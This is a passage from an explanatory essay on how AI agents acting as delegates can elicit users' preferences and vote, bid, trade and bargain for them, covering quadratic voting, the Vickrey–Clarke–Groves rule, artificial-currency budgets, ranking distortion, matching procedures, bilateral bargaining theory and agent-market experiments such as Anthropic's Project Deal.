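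But the ranking, though clear, may not be accurate. Two of the session's most significant proposals received few votes, and the committee's chair thought this was because members expected them to be funded anyway. That expectation would have given members good reason to understate their support. Party leaders also adjusted the final list, so the trial can't show whether the voting method led to better spending. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that in January 2024 a judge ordered Democrats in the legislature to stop using the system because its secret ballots broke the state's open meetings law.

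Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested bonus votes and a simplified form of quadratic voting on 647 Californians, using four propositions being prepared for the 2016 ballot. Participants divided 100 points among the propositions to show how much each mattered to them. Half then received a bonus vote. The other half, who used quadratic voting, chose between four votes weighted 1 each, three weighted 1.2 each, two weighted 1.5 each, or one weighted 2.

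Neither method changed any of the four results. Casella and Sanchez then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each half to see what might happen with other voters. They measured results on a scale where 0% is the result expected from deciding by coin toss and 100% means the side with more points always wins.

| | Bonus-vote sample | Quadratic sample |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 71% | 94% |
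| New method | 85% | 98% |
| Electorates in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |

These figures average over several assumptions about how people vote, and the differences between the methods' scores were not statistically significant. With the votes people actually cast, 28% of minority victories under the bonus vote and 36% under quadratic voting reduced welfare. People also concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% put everything on one proposition, though in theory only 24% should have. A delegate that knew its user's priorities could correct this mistake.

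### Paying in money

Charging people money can make exaggeration costly even in a single decision. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the standard method, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, between 1961 and 1973. It picks the option with the largest total reported value and charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else.

Suppose each point in Tom's and Mara's ratings of the cottage improvements is worth $100 to them. The porch then has the highest combined value, $1,500. Without Mara, Tom would have chosen the jetty, worth $1,000 to him, but he gets the porch, worth $800. Mara pays this $200 difference for a porch worth $700 to her, so her net gain is $500. If her delegate exaggerates enough to win her the sauna, Tom gets only $300 and Mara's charge rises to $700. The sauna is worth $1,000 to her, so her net gain drops to $300.

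The rule is strategy-proof as long as each dollar is worth the same to a person no matter how many they have already paid. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) relies on this assumption when it applies the rule to markets for services between software agents. The payments also have to leave the group. If Tom received the $200 that Mara pays in the example, his delegate could increase that amount by exaggerating how much he wanted the jetty.

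Lalley and Weyl point out that even a very small group can defeat the rule by colluding. If Tom and Mara both claim that the porch is worth a million dollars, a cousin who wants something else will lose. Neither Tom nor Mara will pay anything, because either claim would have been enough without the other, so removing just one wouldn't change the outcome.

The objection about wealth also applies to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. When a point was worth only $50 to Tom because he earned less, the sauna beat the porch, and this rule would choose the sauna too. Honest reports do not solve this problem, because the rule measures what people would pay, which depends on how much money they have.

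Artificial currency is one way to keep the charges but remove the effect of wealth. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a general method for doing this over many rounds. In each round, the method runs a procedure designed for money but deducts the payments from fixed budgets of artificial currency. Someone whose budget falls too low can no longer make claims.

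### Learning from what people do

A delegate could also learn what people value by watching them work. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that watches several people and then tries to do what is best for them as a group. This gives the people a reason to misrepresent their preferences. If the robot averages their behaviour, someone who likes a job moderately does better by acting as if they love it.

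Their follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), presents a program that quickly calculates which exaggeration would benefit a person most. It also shows that people have less reason to exaggerate when they care about the work itself.

For example, suppose Mara, Tom and a neighbour each spend a day on one garden job, and a robot then does whichever job most of them chose, picking at random if there is a tie. A day's work on the apple trees is worth 0.5 to Mara, on the lawn 0.4 and on the path 0.1. Tom has chosen the lawn and the neighbour the path. If Mara cares only about what the robot does, she should choose the lawn, which gets her 0.4, because choosing the trees would lead to a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average. But if she also benefits from her own day's work, choosing the trees is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and choosing the lawn is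 worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she should choose the trees, the job she prefers.

When a person's own work counts as much as the robot's, the share of possible preferences that give them a reason to lie in this kind of vote falls from 1/3 to 1/9. If their work counts for enough, they never gain by lying.

This approach is awkward for delegates, because people use them to avoid doing the work themselves. A delegate could still point to efforts its user has already made, such as driving six hours to the cottage every August. Such evidence is most reliable when the user didn't expect anyone to use it.

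### Giving delegates a budget

Several recent papers propose artificial currency for software agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest giving every user's agent the same amount to bid with. If two users want the same holiday accommodation, one agent could give way in return for currency to spend on something its user cares about more. The aim, taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that nobody should prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Large bids might need the user's approval.

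Tomašev and colleagues warn that giving agents equal budgets won't make up for differences in their ability. If two agents each have 12,000 units and want loads for which the next-highest bid is 3,000, an agent that predicts this can bid 3,001 and win three loads, with almost enough left for a fourth. An agent that bids 6,000 each time wins only two. Charging the winner the second-highest bid would remove this advantage, but an agent that knows when to save would still have an edge.

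An equal budget also hides differences in what people have at stake overall. Suppose every dispute about the cottage matters ten times as much to Mara as to Tom, so that her stakes are 30 and 10 while his are 3 and 1. Under the quota, her "low" still loses to his "high", though she loses 10 and he gains only 3. A larger quota for Mara could help, but someone would have to judge that she deserves it, which is the interpersonal comparison that budgets seemed to avoid. Feeding America makes this comparison openly by counting poor people. It also set up a committee to hear appeals from food banks whose needs the formula missed, but no food bank has ever appealed.

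Delegates might also pool their budgets. Under quadratic voting, 64 credits buy Mara eight votes. If she and a friend each spend 32 credits on her question, they get 11.3 votes for the same total, and she can return the favour on a question that matters to him. Richard Hasen expects collusion to undermine quadratic voting in practice, according to a wiki page on *Quadratic Voting*. Delegates could arrange such swaps far more easily than human voters can. Linking decisions protects better against collusion. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's version, the procedure checks whether a group's reports match in ways that chance would not explain, and replaces suspicious reports with random ones. They prove that a group's gains from colluding then shrink toward zero as the number of decisions grows.

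Theory and simulations offer some support for budgets. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) studies buyers who spread fixed credits across items, and proves a guarantee about their total gains that holds in every equilibrium. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes systems in which people repeatedly bid tokens for resources, and the tokens they spend go back to the group, much as Feeding America's shares do at midnight. In *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (2026), simulated agents used credit balances to decide who should give way when their routes crossed. They were about as efficient as agents using standard methods, and shared the burden of replanning more fairly. These agents followed fixed rules, so the simulation doesn't show how well a language model would judge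 what its user would give up for a later claim.

A food bank could use a human delegate by describing its needs in broad terms to a Feeding America employee, who would then bid on its behalf. Prendergast reports that directors used this service only when they were on holiday, and takes this as a sign that small food banks could manage the auctions themselves. It could also mean that directors didn't trust someone else to decide how many shares a load of cereal was worth to them.

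## Agents that learn a reader's tastes in a five-minute chat

The food bank directors mostly bid for themselves, so nobody found out how well an employee would have bid with only a broad description of each warehouse's needs. Anthropic's book market, published in September 2026, tested delegates in roughly that position. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to find each of them a book they would enjoy over the summer.

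The agents and their readers ranked the same ten books, and the agents' score of 61% is the share of pairs they put in the same order as their readers. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents matched their readers on about 27, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing.

Five minutes is too short to rank books by asking which of two a reader prefers. Sorting ten books this way can take 22 questions, even if the agent picks the questions perfectly, which leaves 14 seconds for each. The agent has to work instead from remarks such as "I like crime novels, but nothing too gory" and guess how they apply to books the reader never mentioned.

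The score also weights every pair equally, so an agent loses as much for ranking a close second above a reader's favourite as for ranking a book she would never finish above one she would enjoy.

### Why missing information cost so much

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, even though they knew so little about their readers. A simple model suggests why the missing information still did most of the damage. Suppose a reader's enjoyment of different books follows a bell curve, and the agent's guesses are correlated with it. If the agent gets a share *p* of pairs right and always brings home the book it ranks first, the reader gets on average this fraction of the possible gain over a random book:

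sin(π(*p* − ½))

| Pairs the agent gets right | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 61% | 34% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

At 61%, an agent that wins every negotiation still gets its reader only about a third of the benefit that a perfect choice among ten books would add. An agent that knew its reader's tastes perfectly could do about as well by getting the reader's third or fourth choice every time. The loss comes from negotiating for the wrong book, so better negotiating can't recover it.

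Some of the facts an agent lacks have nothing to do with taste. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an earlier market in second-hand goods, an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

After the book market, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. In a single run, it is hard to tell whether an agent was skilful or just happened to meet somebody with the right book, and repetition averages out some of this luck. An agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did. A user who tells an agent to drive a hard bargain may therefore affect the outcome less than whoever chose the model. The agent also learns nothing from such an instruction about which books the user likes.

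### Ways of asking

An agent with a little more time could ask its reader several kinds of question.

| Question | What the answer adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking: "Put these books in order." | Which book she prefers in every pair | Says nothing about the gaps |
| Rating: "Score each book out of 10." | Rough gaps | One reader's 7 may be another's 9 |
| Points: "Divide 100 points among them." | How much each book counts relative to the others | Adding a book to the list takes points from the rest |
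| Lottery: "This one for certain, or a 60% chance of your favourite?" | Gaps measured in probabilities | Needs many questions, and the answers may conflict |
| Price: "What would you pay for it?" | Gaps measured in dollars | Depends on income, and on whether the library has a copy |
| Past choices: "What did you read last year?" | What she chose when it counted | Includes presents and whatever the airport sold |

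The lottery method from the Cardiff and Bangkok example is the most exact in theory, but it is slow. With ten books, the favourite and the least favourite fix the ends of the scale, and the other eight each need a probability. Four choices per book would narrow each probability to a range of about six percentage points, so the reader would have to answer 32 questions.

A language model can also turn a free-form description of someone's preferences into numbers. In an experiment that Gili Rusak, Benjamin Manning and John Horton reported in 2025, people described in their own words what they wanted from several possible roles, and a model estimated from each description how much the person valued each role. The researchers used these values to assign people to roles, partly through a procedure in which participants spend equal budgets of artificial money on chances of getting each role. When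 many people wanted the same roles, participants preferred the assignments based on the model's values to those from simpler methods. Few people would have the patience to fill in the numbers this procedure needs, so a model that can estimate them makes it more practical.

### What a ranking hides

Suppose two readers, Alice and George, are sharing out three books, and having two books is worth the sum of their separate values. Alice ranks them *x*, *y*, *z* and George ranks them *x*, *z*, *y*. Their agents give Alice *x* and George the other two. Whether this is a good division depends on numbers that the rankings leave out:

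| | *x* | *y* | *z* | Alice gets *x*, George gets *y* and *z* | The reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: Alice | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Case 1: George | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Case 2: Alice | 12 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Case 2: George | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

In the first case, both gain by swapping all their books. Alice likes all three books almost equally and would rather have two than one, while George cares only about *x*. In the second case, the same swap would hurt them both. Each agent needs to know only how its own reader would trade one book for two, not how Alice's feelings compare with George's.

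An agent needs only its user's ranking to judge a one-for-one swap that is certain. To decide whether to wait for a better offer, it also needs to know how much more the user values one book than another. Suppose Alice's agent is offered her second-choice book. If it refuses, it has an even chance of getting her favourite and will otherwise end up with her third choice. If her favourite is worth 10 to her and her third choice 2, waiting is worth 6 on average. The agent should therefore take the offer if her second choice is worth 9 to her, but refuse it if it is worth 3.

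In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of how much value can be lost when a rule uses only rankings. A rule's distortion is the highest possible total value divided by the total the rule achieves, in the worst case across all the individual values that fit the rankings. A distortion of 1 would mean that using only rankings loses no value.

Without a common scale, the distortion has no limit, because one reader's value for a book could be any number, even a million. The usual remedy is to normalise the values so that each person's add up to 1. Suppose Alice and George both prefer *x* to *y*, and each will get one of the two books. A rule that gives Alice *x* does worst when she values both books at 0.5 and George values *x* at 1 and *y* at 0. The total is then 0.5, while the opposite assignment would give 1.5, so the distortion is 3. Tossing a coin to decide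 who gets *x* gives an average total of 1 and cuts the distortion to 1.5.

When a group has to choose one of *m* options, the distortion of the best rule without lotteries grows in proportion to *m*². Ioannis Caragiannis and Procaccia showed in 2011 that even plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, grows no faster than this. Craig Boutilier and colleagues later showed that lotteries reduce the distortion to roughly √*m*. For ten options, ignoring constant factors, the distortion is 100 without lotteries and about 3 with them.

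Other assumptions give better guarantees. One is that people and options are points on a map and everyone prefers closer options, which limits the combinations of rankings that can occur. Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues proved that, without lotteries, no rule based only on these rankings can guarantee a total distance less than three times the minimum. In 2020, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a rule that guarantees at most three times the minimum. The assumption might suit readers whose tastes run from light to serious, but it fits poorly when readers compete for one book, because two readers with identical tastes still can't both take it home.

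These are worst cases, and ordinary losses are smaller. In the example with two books, suppose each reader's value for the favourite is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. Always giving Alice *x* yields an average total of 1, while the best assignment averages 1.17, so the loss is 14%.

Asking for a few numerical values can also help a lot. For assigning *n* items to *n* people, the best rules that use only rankings and lotteries have a distortion of about √*n*. Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues showed in 2022 that a procedure can match this using rankings without a lottery if it also asks each person for the value of two well-chosen items. An agent with one minute left should therefore probably ask how much its reader would mind missing a particular book, instead of refining the bottom of the list.

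### Telling an agent or showing it

All of these questions assume that users can describe what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an agent learns more from people's descriptions or from their choices. They recruited American adults online and analysed results from 267, after excluding people whose instructions were uninformative or contained pasted text.

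Each participant chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. With those choices still on the screen, they then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices. The researchers gave the original choices to one agent and the written instructions to another, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. They then checked how many of the new choices each agent predicted correctly. Participants had a reason to take care because an agent's choices could determine their bonus.

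The agent that saw past choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and the agent that read instructions predicted 71%. The difference is statistically significant but comes to less than half a question out of 13. More strikingly, an agent needed to see only two past choices to do as well as it did with the instructions, which took a minute or more to write.

The design somewhat favoured choices. Most of the new lotteries were slight variations on the old ones, so an agent could sometimes repeat an earlier answer. A reader's past purchases are a less direct guide to ten unfamiliar books. The score also treated people's later choices as the truth. If someone writes that she wants to read more history and then picks another thriller, this method counts her description as an error, even though she may prefer her agent to follow it.

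When an AI facing the same task wrote the instructions, agents that followed them predicted about as well as agents that saw the choices, so the problem was not with words in themselves. The participants' own instructions also worked about as well as the choices when they resembled the AI's. This suggests that an agent could draft a description from a few choices and let its user correct it, though Ellis and Huang did not test corrections.

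The average conceals large differences between people. About half of the participants were better represented by their choices, a quarter by their instructions, and a quarter equally well by both. Choices had the biggest advantage for people who often showed a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Here is an example with made-up amounts:

- A sure $30, or an 80% chance of $40
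- A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $40

Many people take the sure $30 in the first pair and the chance of $40 in the second. But the second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so anyone who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions must choose the same way both times. If $40 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that $30 has a utility of at least 0.8, and the second implies that it has a utility of at most 0.8. Unless the person is exactly indifferent both times, no single utility for $30 is consistent with both choices.

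An agent that measures intensity with lotteries will therefore get different numbers for such a user depending on which lotteries it offers. Ellis and Huang found that people with this pattern were harder to predict from either source, especially from their own instructions.

Users can't reliably tell which method suits them. Before making the new choices, each participant decided whether an agent should receive their past choices or their instructions. They mostly picked the one they believed would do better, but they were right no more often than chance. A user's confidence in a delegate is therefore poor evidence that it has learned their preferences.

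The results were similar with GPT-5.4, except that Claude was more likely to follow a person's instructions when those instructions and the person's past choices pointed to different lotteries. Two delegates with the same information about the same user could therefore report different preferences just because their developers trained them differently.

### Rankings can still be false

Some procedures use only rankings, so a delegate has no numbers to inflate. One of them, top trading cycles, would suit a book swap. Everyone points to the person holding the book they most want. This always forms at least one closed loop, and everyone in it gives their book to the person pointing at them and leaves. The others then point again, until no one is left.

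Suppose Alice has a history book, George a thriller and Nora a cookbook. Alice wants the thriller, George the cookbook and Nora the history, and each of them likes their own book second best. No two of them would both accept a swap, so agents that traded only in pairs would make no trades. The top trading cycles procedure finds the three-way trade that gives everyone their favourite. Roth proved in 1982 that the procedure is also strategy-proof.

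Other procedures reward a false ranking. Suppose three donated books, *x*, *y* and *z*, go first to people who rank them first, with a draw to settle ties. Whatever remains goes to people who rank it second, and so on. Alice, George and Nora all prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, but their values differ:

| | *x* | *y* | *z* | Average result if all are honest | If Alice's agent ranks *y* first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
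| Alice | 10 | 9 | 0 | 6.3 | 9 |
| George | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3.7 | 5 |
| Nora | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3.7 | 5 |

Honest rankings give everyone an equal chance of each book. If Alice's agent falsely ranks *y* first, she is certain to get it, and she gives up very little because she likes *y* almost as much as *x*. George and Nora also gain, because each now has an even chance of getting *x*, which they badly want.

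The false ranking helps because it conveys true information about intensity that the honest ranking could not. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda made this point about school admissions in 2011. A strategy-proof alternative, such as letting people choose in random order, would leave all three with the average results they get from honest rankings. It would protect Alice from a badly judged lie, but it would also ignore how little she minds getting *y*.

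In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) compared free negotiation between language-model agents with several standard procedures for pairing people with places. They framed the same problems as matching workers with jobs, pupils with high schools or children with nurseries. The procedures generally produced more efficient and more stable results than negotiation did. A result is stable if no applicant and school would both prefer each other to what they got.

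In deferred acceptance, one of the procedures, every applicant first applies to their top choice. Each school provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until no school rejects anyone. Applicants can't gain by lying about their rankings, but two of them may each prefer the other's place. An adjusted version allows some of these swaps, but applicants can then occasionally gain by lying.

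Under both versions, the agents reported their rankings truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But they were not always more truthful under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, than under adjusted deferred acceptance, which is not. A false report under top trading cycles can never make the user better off, so at least some of the agents' false reports there were mistakes. A designer who wants honest delegates therefore has to test the models as well as prove that the mechanism is strategy-proof.

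Truthfulness here means passing on a ranking that the agent already has, whether or not that ranking matches the user's own.

### Reporting a guess

How an unsure delegate can answer honestly depends on how the procedure uses its answer. If a strategy-proof procedure uses rankings, the delegate should rank the options by its best estimates of their average value. Suppose George's delegate thinks he is equally likely to love a novel, making it worth 10 to him, or to hate it, making it worth 0. The delegate should rank a cookbook that is certainly worth 6 to him above the novel, which has an average value of 5.

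If the procedure adds up numbers on a common scale, reporting the average is again best for the group. Say a book is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to George, while Alice's delegate knows it is worth 7 to her. George's delegate reports 6, and Alice gets the book. If his delegate had reported 10 to be on the safe side, George would have got the book, which is worth only 6 to him on average.

It would be better still for George's delegate to ask him. George would then get the book whenever it was worth 10 to him, and Alice would get it otherwise, which raises the average total from 7 to 8.5. If the book were worth 12 to Alice, George's answer couldn't change who got it, so his delegate wouldn't need to ask.

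Reporting averages is unfair to readers whose agents know less about them. In the bell-curve model, an agent that gets 61% of pairs right should make estimates that spread only about a third as widely as its reader's true values, because it can't reliably tell the best books from the middling ones. Its reader will seem only mildly interested in everything. If George talks to his agent for five minutes and Alice talks to hers for an hour, Alice will win most of the books they both want, even if they care equally and both agents accurately report what they know.

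Rescaling everybody's numbers to run from 0 to 1 would restore George's influence, but it would also hide his agent's uncertainty about his tastes. Cautious estimates of 6, 5 and 4 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do confident estimates of 10, 5 and 0. The procedure can distinguish the two cases only if the agent reports its uncertainty along with its estimates. It could then have the agent ask George about a contested book before deciding who gets it.

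## Agents buying and selling second-hand goods

An agent that knows exactly how much its user wants something still has to decide how much of that to reveal. Suppose Mara wants a second-hand bicycle and would pay up to $90. Leo is selling one and would accept as little as $30. Their delegates are bargaining over how to divide the $60 gap.

If Mara's delegate says that she has been looking for this exact model for months, Leo's delegate will suspect that she would pay a high price, and it will hold out for more. A buyer's delegate therefore usually gains by understating how much the buyer wants the item. A seller's delegate gains by overstating how much the seller values the item, though it should play down any hint that he needs the cash by Friday.

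An agent that reveals its user's limit can lose the user money. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, one agent followed fixed rules and earned its user an average surplus of 0.70, on a scale where 0 means a deal at the user's limit. When the researchers added one sentence stating that limit and left the strategy unchanged, every agreement was exactly at the limit. An agent can avoid this loss without lying by not revealing the limit.

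### Splitting the difference

Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) examines how much a buyer should understate, and a seller overstate, what an item is worth to them when both submit sealed prices. In the simplest version, the item sells at the midpoint of the two prices if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, and otherwise does not sell.

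Let the item be worth *v* to the buyer and *c* to the seller, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each side knows only its own value. The game has many equilibria, but in the one that economists usually study, the offers are

buyer's bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12

seller's ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4

If 1 stands for $120, the buyer bids two thirds of their value plus $10, and the seller asks two thirds of theirs plus $30. Mara values the bicycle at $90 and bids $70, Leo values it at $30 and asks $50, and it sells for $60. The price would have been the same if both offers had been honest, but if only one delegate had been honest, its user would have got a worse price.

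Mara's delegate doesn't know Leo's value, so his ask could be anything from $30 to $110. This is how three possible bids would turn out:

| Mara's bid | Chance of a sale | Average price if there is a sale | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 (honest) | 75% | $75 | $11.25 |
| $70 | 50% | $60 | $15.00 |
| $50 | 25% | $45 | $11.25 |

If she bid $71 instead of $70, she would add a 1-in-80 chance of a purchase that leaves her $20 better off, which is worth 25 cents on average. She would also pay 50 cents more in the half of cases where she would have bought anyway, which costs her 25 cents on average. The gain and the cost cancel out, so $70 is her best bid. Compared with bidding honestly, damping by $20 raises her average gain by a third, but damping by $40 doesn't raise it at all.

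The shading also prevents some worthwhile sales. If Leo valued the bicycle at $75, he would ask $80, the sale would fall through, and a gain of $15 would be lost. In this equilibrium the item sells only if it is worth at least $30 more to the buyer than to the seller (1/4 on the original scale). Half of all pairs could gain from a sale, but only 28% make one. The lost sales are those with the smallest gains, so the pairs still realise 84% of the possible gains.

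Delegates that misjudge each other can do much worse. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) replaces equilibrium reasoning with simpler kinds that people often show in experiments. A "level 1" trader assumes that the other side's offer is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. It underestimates how much the other side will shade, so it shades by $10 more than in equilibrium. A "level 2" trader expects to meet a level 1 trader and shades slightly less than in equilibrium.

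| How both sides bargain | Gap needed for a sale | Pairs that trade | Possible gains realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | $0 | 50% | 100% |
| Level 2 | $20 | 35% | Over 90% |
| In equilibrium | $30 | 28% | 84% |
| Level 1 | $60 | 12.5% | 50% |

An extra $10 of shading on each side is enough to cut the realised gains from 84% to 50%.

### Why better rules can't save every sale

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer procedure can rescue all of the lost sales. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller who are neutral towards risk. Each knows their own value for the item but only the range and likelihood of the other's. The two values are independent, every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap. Under these conditions, no procedure can meet all of these requirements when both sides act in their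 own interest:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal puts in money.

By the revelation principle, the theorem applies to haggling, sealed offers and mediators alike.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule shows why a fully efficient procedure needs a subsidy. To give both sides a reason to report their values honestly, it charges Mara only Leo's value of $30 and pays Leo her value of $90. Each gains the full $60 difference between their values, and an outsider has to supply the missing $60. Across all possible pairs in the example, the subsidy averages $20, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no fully efficient procedure can work with a smaller average subsidy.

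Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales have to fail. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the buyer's value would exceed the seller's by $40 on average. Under any rules that need no subsidy, the average gap in completed sales must be at least $60, so many sales with small gains cannot take place. Splitting the difference produces an average gap of exactly $60, and in this example no other bargaining game produces larger total gains.

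Whether every worthwhile sale can happen depends on the conditions. If everyone knows that the buyer values the item more than the seller does, any price between the seller's range of possible values and the buyer's works. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example with overlapping ranges, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 completes every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person. They show that full efficiency becomes possible if people are averse enough to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices enough.

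A fixed price also removes the reason to damp. Suppose a website prices the bicycle at $60 and asks each delegate for a yes or no. Neither side can gain from a false answer. Sales happen only when the buyer's value is above $60 and the seller's is below it, which realises 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% for splitting the difference. McAfee (2007) proves in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that some fixed price realises at least half of the possible gains when the seller's median value is below the buyer's. The loss of nine percentage points might be acceptable, since neither delegate has to wonder whether the other is bluffing.

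### A desperate cowboy in an office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal*, run in December 2025 and published in April 2026, let agents haggle freely over real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then traded on the office messaging platform without consulting their users again.

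Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

One employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck" who would be much happier if he got whatever he was bargaining for. The agent advertised for a bicycle that would turn everything around for a poor, tired cowboy, and mentioned that he had up to $100 to spend. By the logic of price bargaining, amplifying the wish and disclosing the limit were both mistakes. Yet when a seller's agent suggested $75 for an old folding bicycle in need of repair, Rowan's agent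 offered $55 and got it for $65. In another copy of the market, where Haiku instead of Opus represented the seller, Rowan's agent got the same bicycle for $38.

Nobody ran the market with a less desperate version of Rowan's agent, so we can't tell what the pleading cost him. Anthropic did compare users who asked for aggressive bargaining with those who didn't, and Opus with Haiku. The *p*-value in the last column is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

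| | Estimated difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive instructions: chance that an item sells | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
| Aggressive instructions: sale price, allowing for asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 |
| Aggressive instructions: price paid by buyers | +$0.56 | 0.778 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: price received by sellers | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
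| Opus instead of Haiku: price paid by buyers | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

Before the adjustment for asking prices, aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item. In their interviews, they had also named asking prices about $26 higher, which accounted for almost all of the difference. But an asking price is itself a claim about how much the seller values the item. High asking prices may have raised the sale prices, or these sellers may have had better things to sell. The adjusted result suggests only that aggressive instructions added little beyond the asking price.

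The result for buyers is also imprecise. Its *p*-value implies a margin of error of about $4 either way, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did without the experiment detecting it.

The differences between the models are clearer, and they are large for a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, let several buyers bid it up, and sold it for $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. Some of the average price difference could come from Opus agents finding better trading partners, since Anthropic randomised the models but not who traded with whom.

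Users didn't notice the difference in how well the two models bargained. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they compared the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. A user who judges a delegate by whether its deals feel fair may therefore keep using one that bargains poorly.

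All the participants were volunteers who worked for an AI company and traded with colleagues. One told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". A pilot like this can show that agents are able to find each other, negotiate and close real sales, but not how they would fare against a company trying to profit from them. The comparison between models is more reliable than the unusual sample might suggest, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same person's results under both. Users chose their own instructions, however, so those who wanted aggressive agents may have differed from the rest in other ways.

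### How a delegate gives its user away

A delegate can reveal how much its user would pay even if it never pleads. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. They told the buyers' agents to pay as little as possible and gave them budgets ranging from below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. The average discount shrank as the budget grew, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest averages.

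Part of this gap is automatic, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't pay the retail price. But agents with large budgets also tended to accept an offer as soon as it fell within the budget, instead of pushing for less. Some weaker models told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price, though the stronger models didn't overpay in this way. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

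A user could respond by understating the strength of their preference to their own delegate. If Mara tells hers that she can spend only $70, it will probably bargain harder, and it can't reveal her real limit because it doesn't know it. But it will reject a final offer of $80, which she would gladly have accepted.

Withholding the number may not help if the delegate has a detailed description of its user. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had agents shop for wireless headphones. Some agents had a secret budget between $50 and $500. Others had only a description of the shopper, such as a graduate student short of money or a serious audiophile. The researchers had matched each description to one of the same amounts. Another agent then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

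With a secret budget, each extra $100 in the true amount raised the estimate by only $21, compared with $100 with a description. Removing all mention of the shopper's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations only reduced that increase to $93, because the agents' shopping behaviour was enough to indicate the amount. The student's agent, for instance, discussed at length whether better headphones were worth another $40.

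Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part, so the agent making the estimates probably shared the shopping agents' stereotypes about students and audiophiles. The researchers also chose the target amounts instead of measuring what such people would really pay. Nobody lost money, because the seller's agent worked from a fixed list of prices and could offer only small discounts. The experiment shows that a seller could learn a lot from the conversation, but it doesn't show how much the seller could then charge.

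Alavi and Nozari argue that instructions can't stop this leak, because the agent reveals information about its user by shopping well for them. They instead propose changes to the system, such as an anonymising intermediary, with some loss of personalisation. But their evidence comes from editing conversations afterwards, which is different from telling an agent to shop like someone with less money. Such an instruction might hide more, but it might also lead the agent to buy the wrong headphones.

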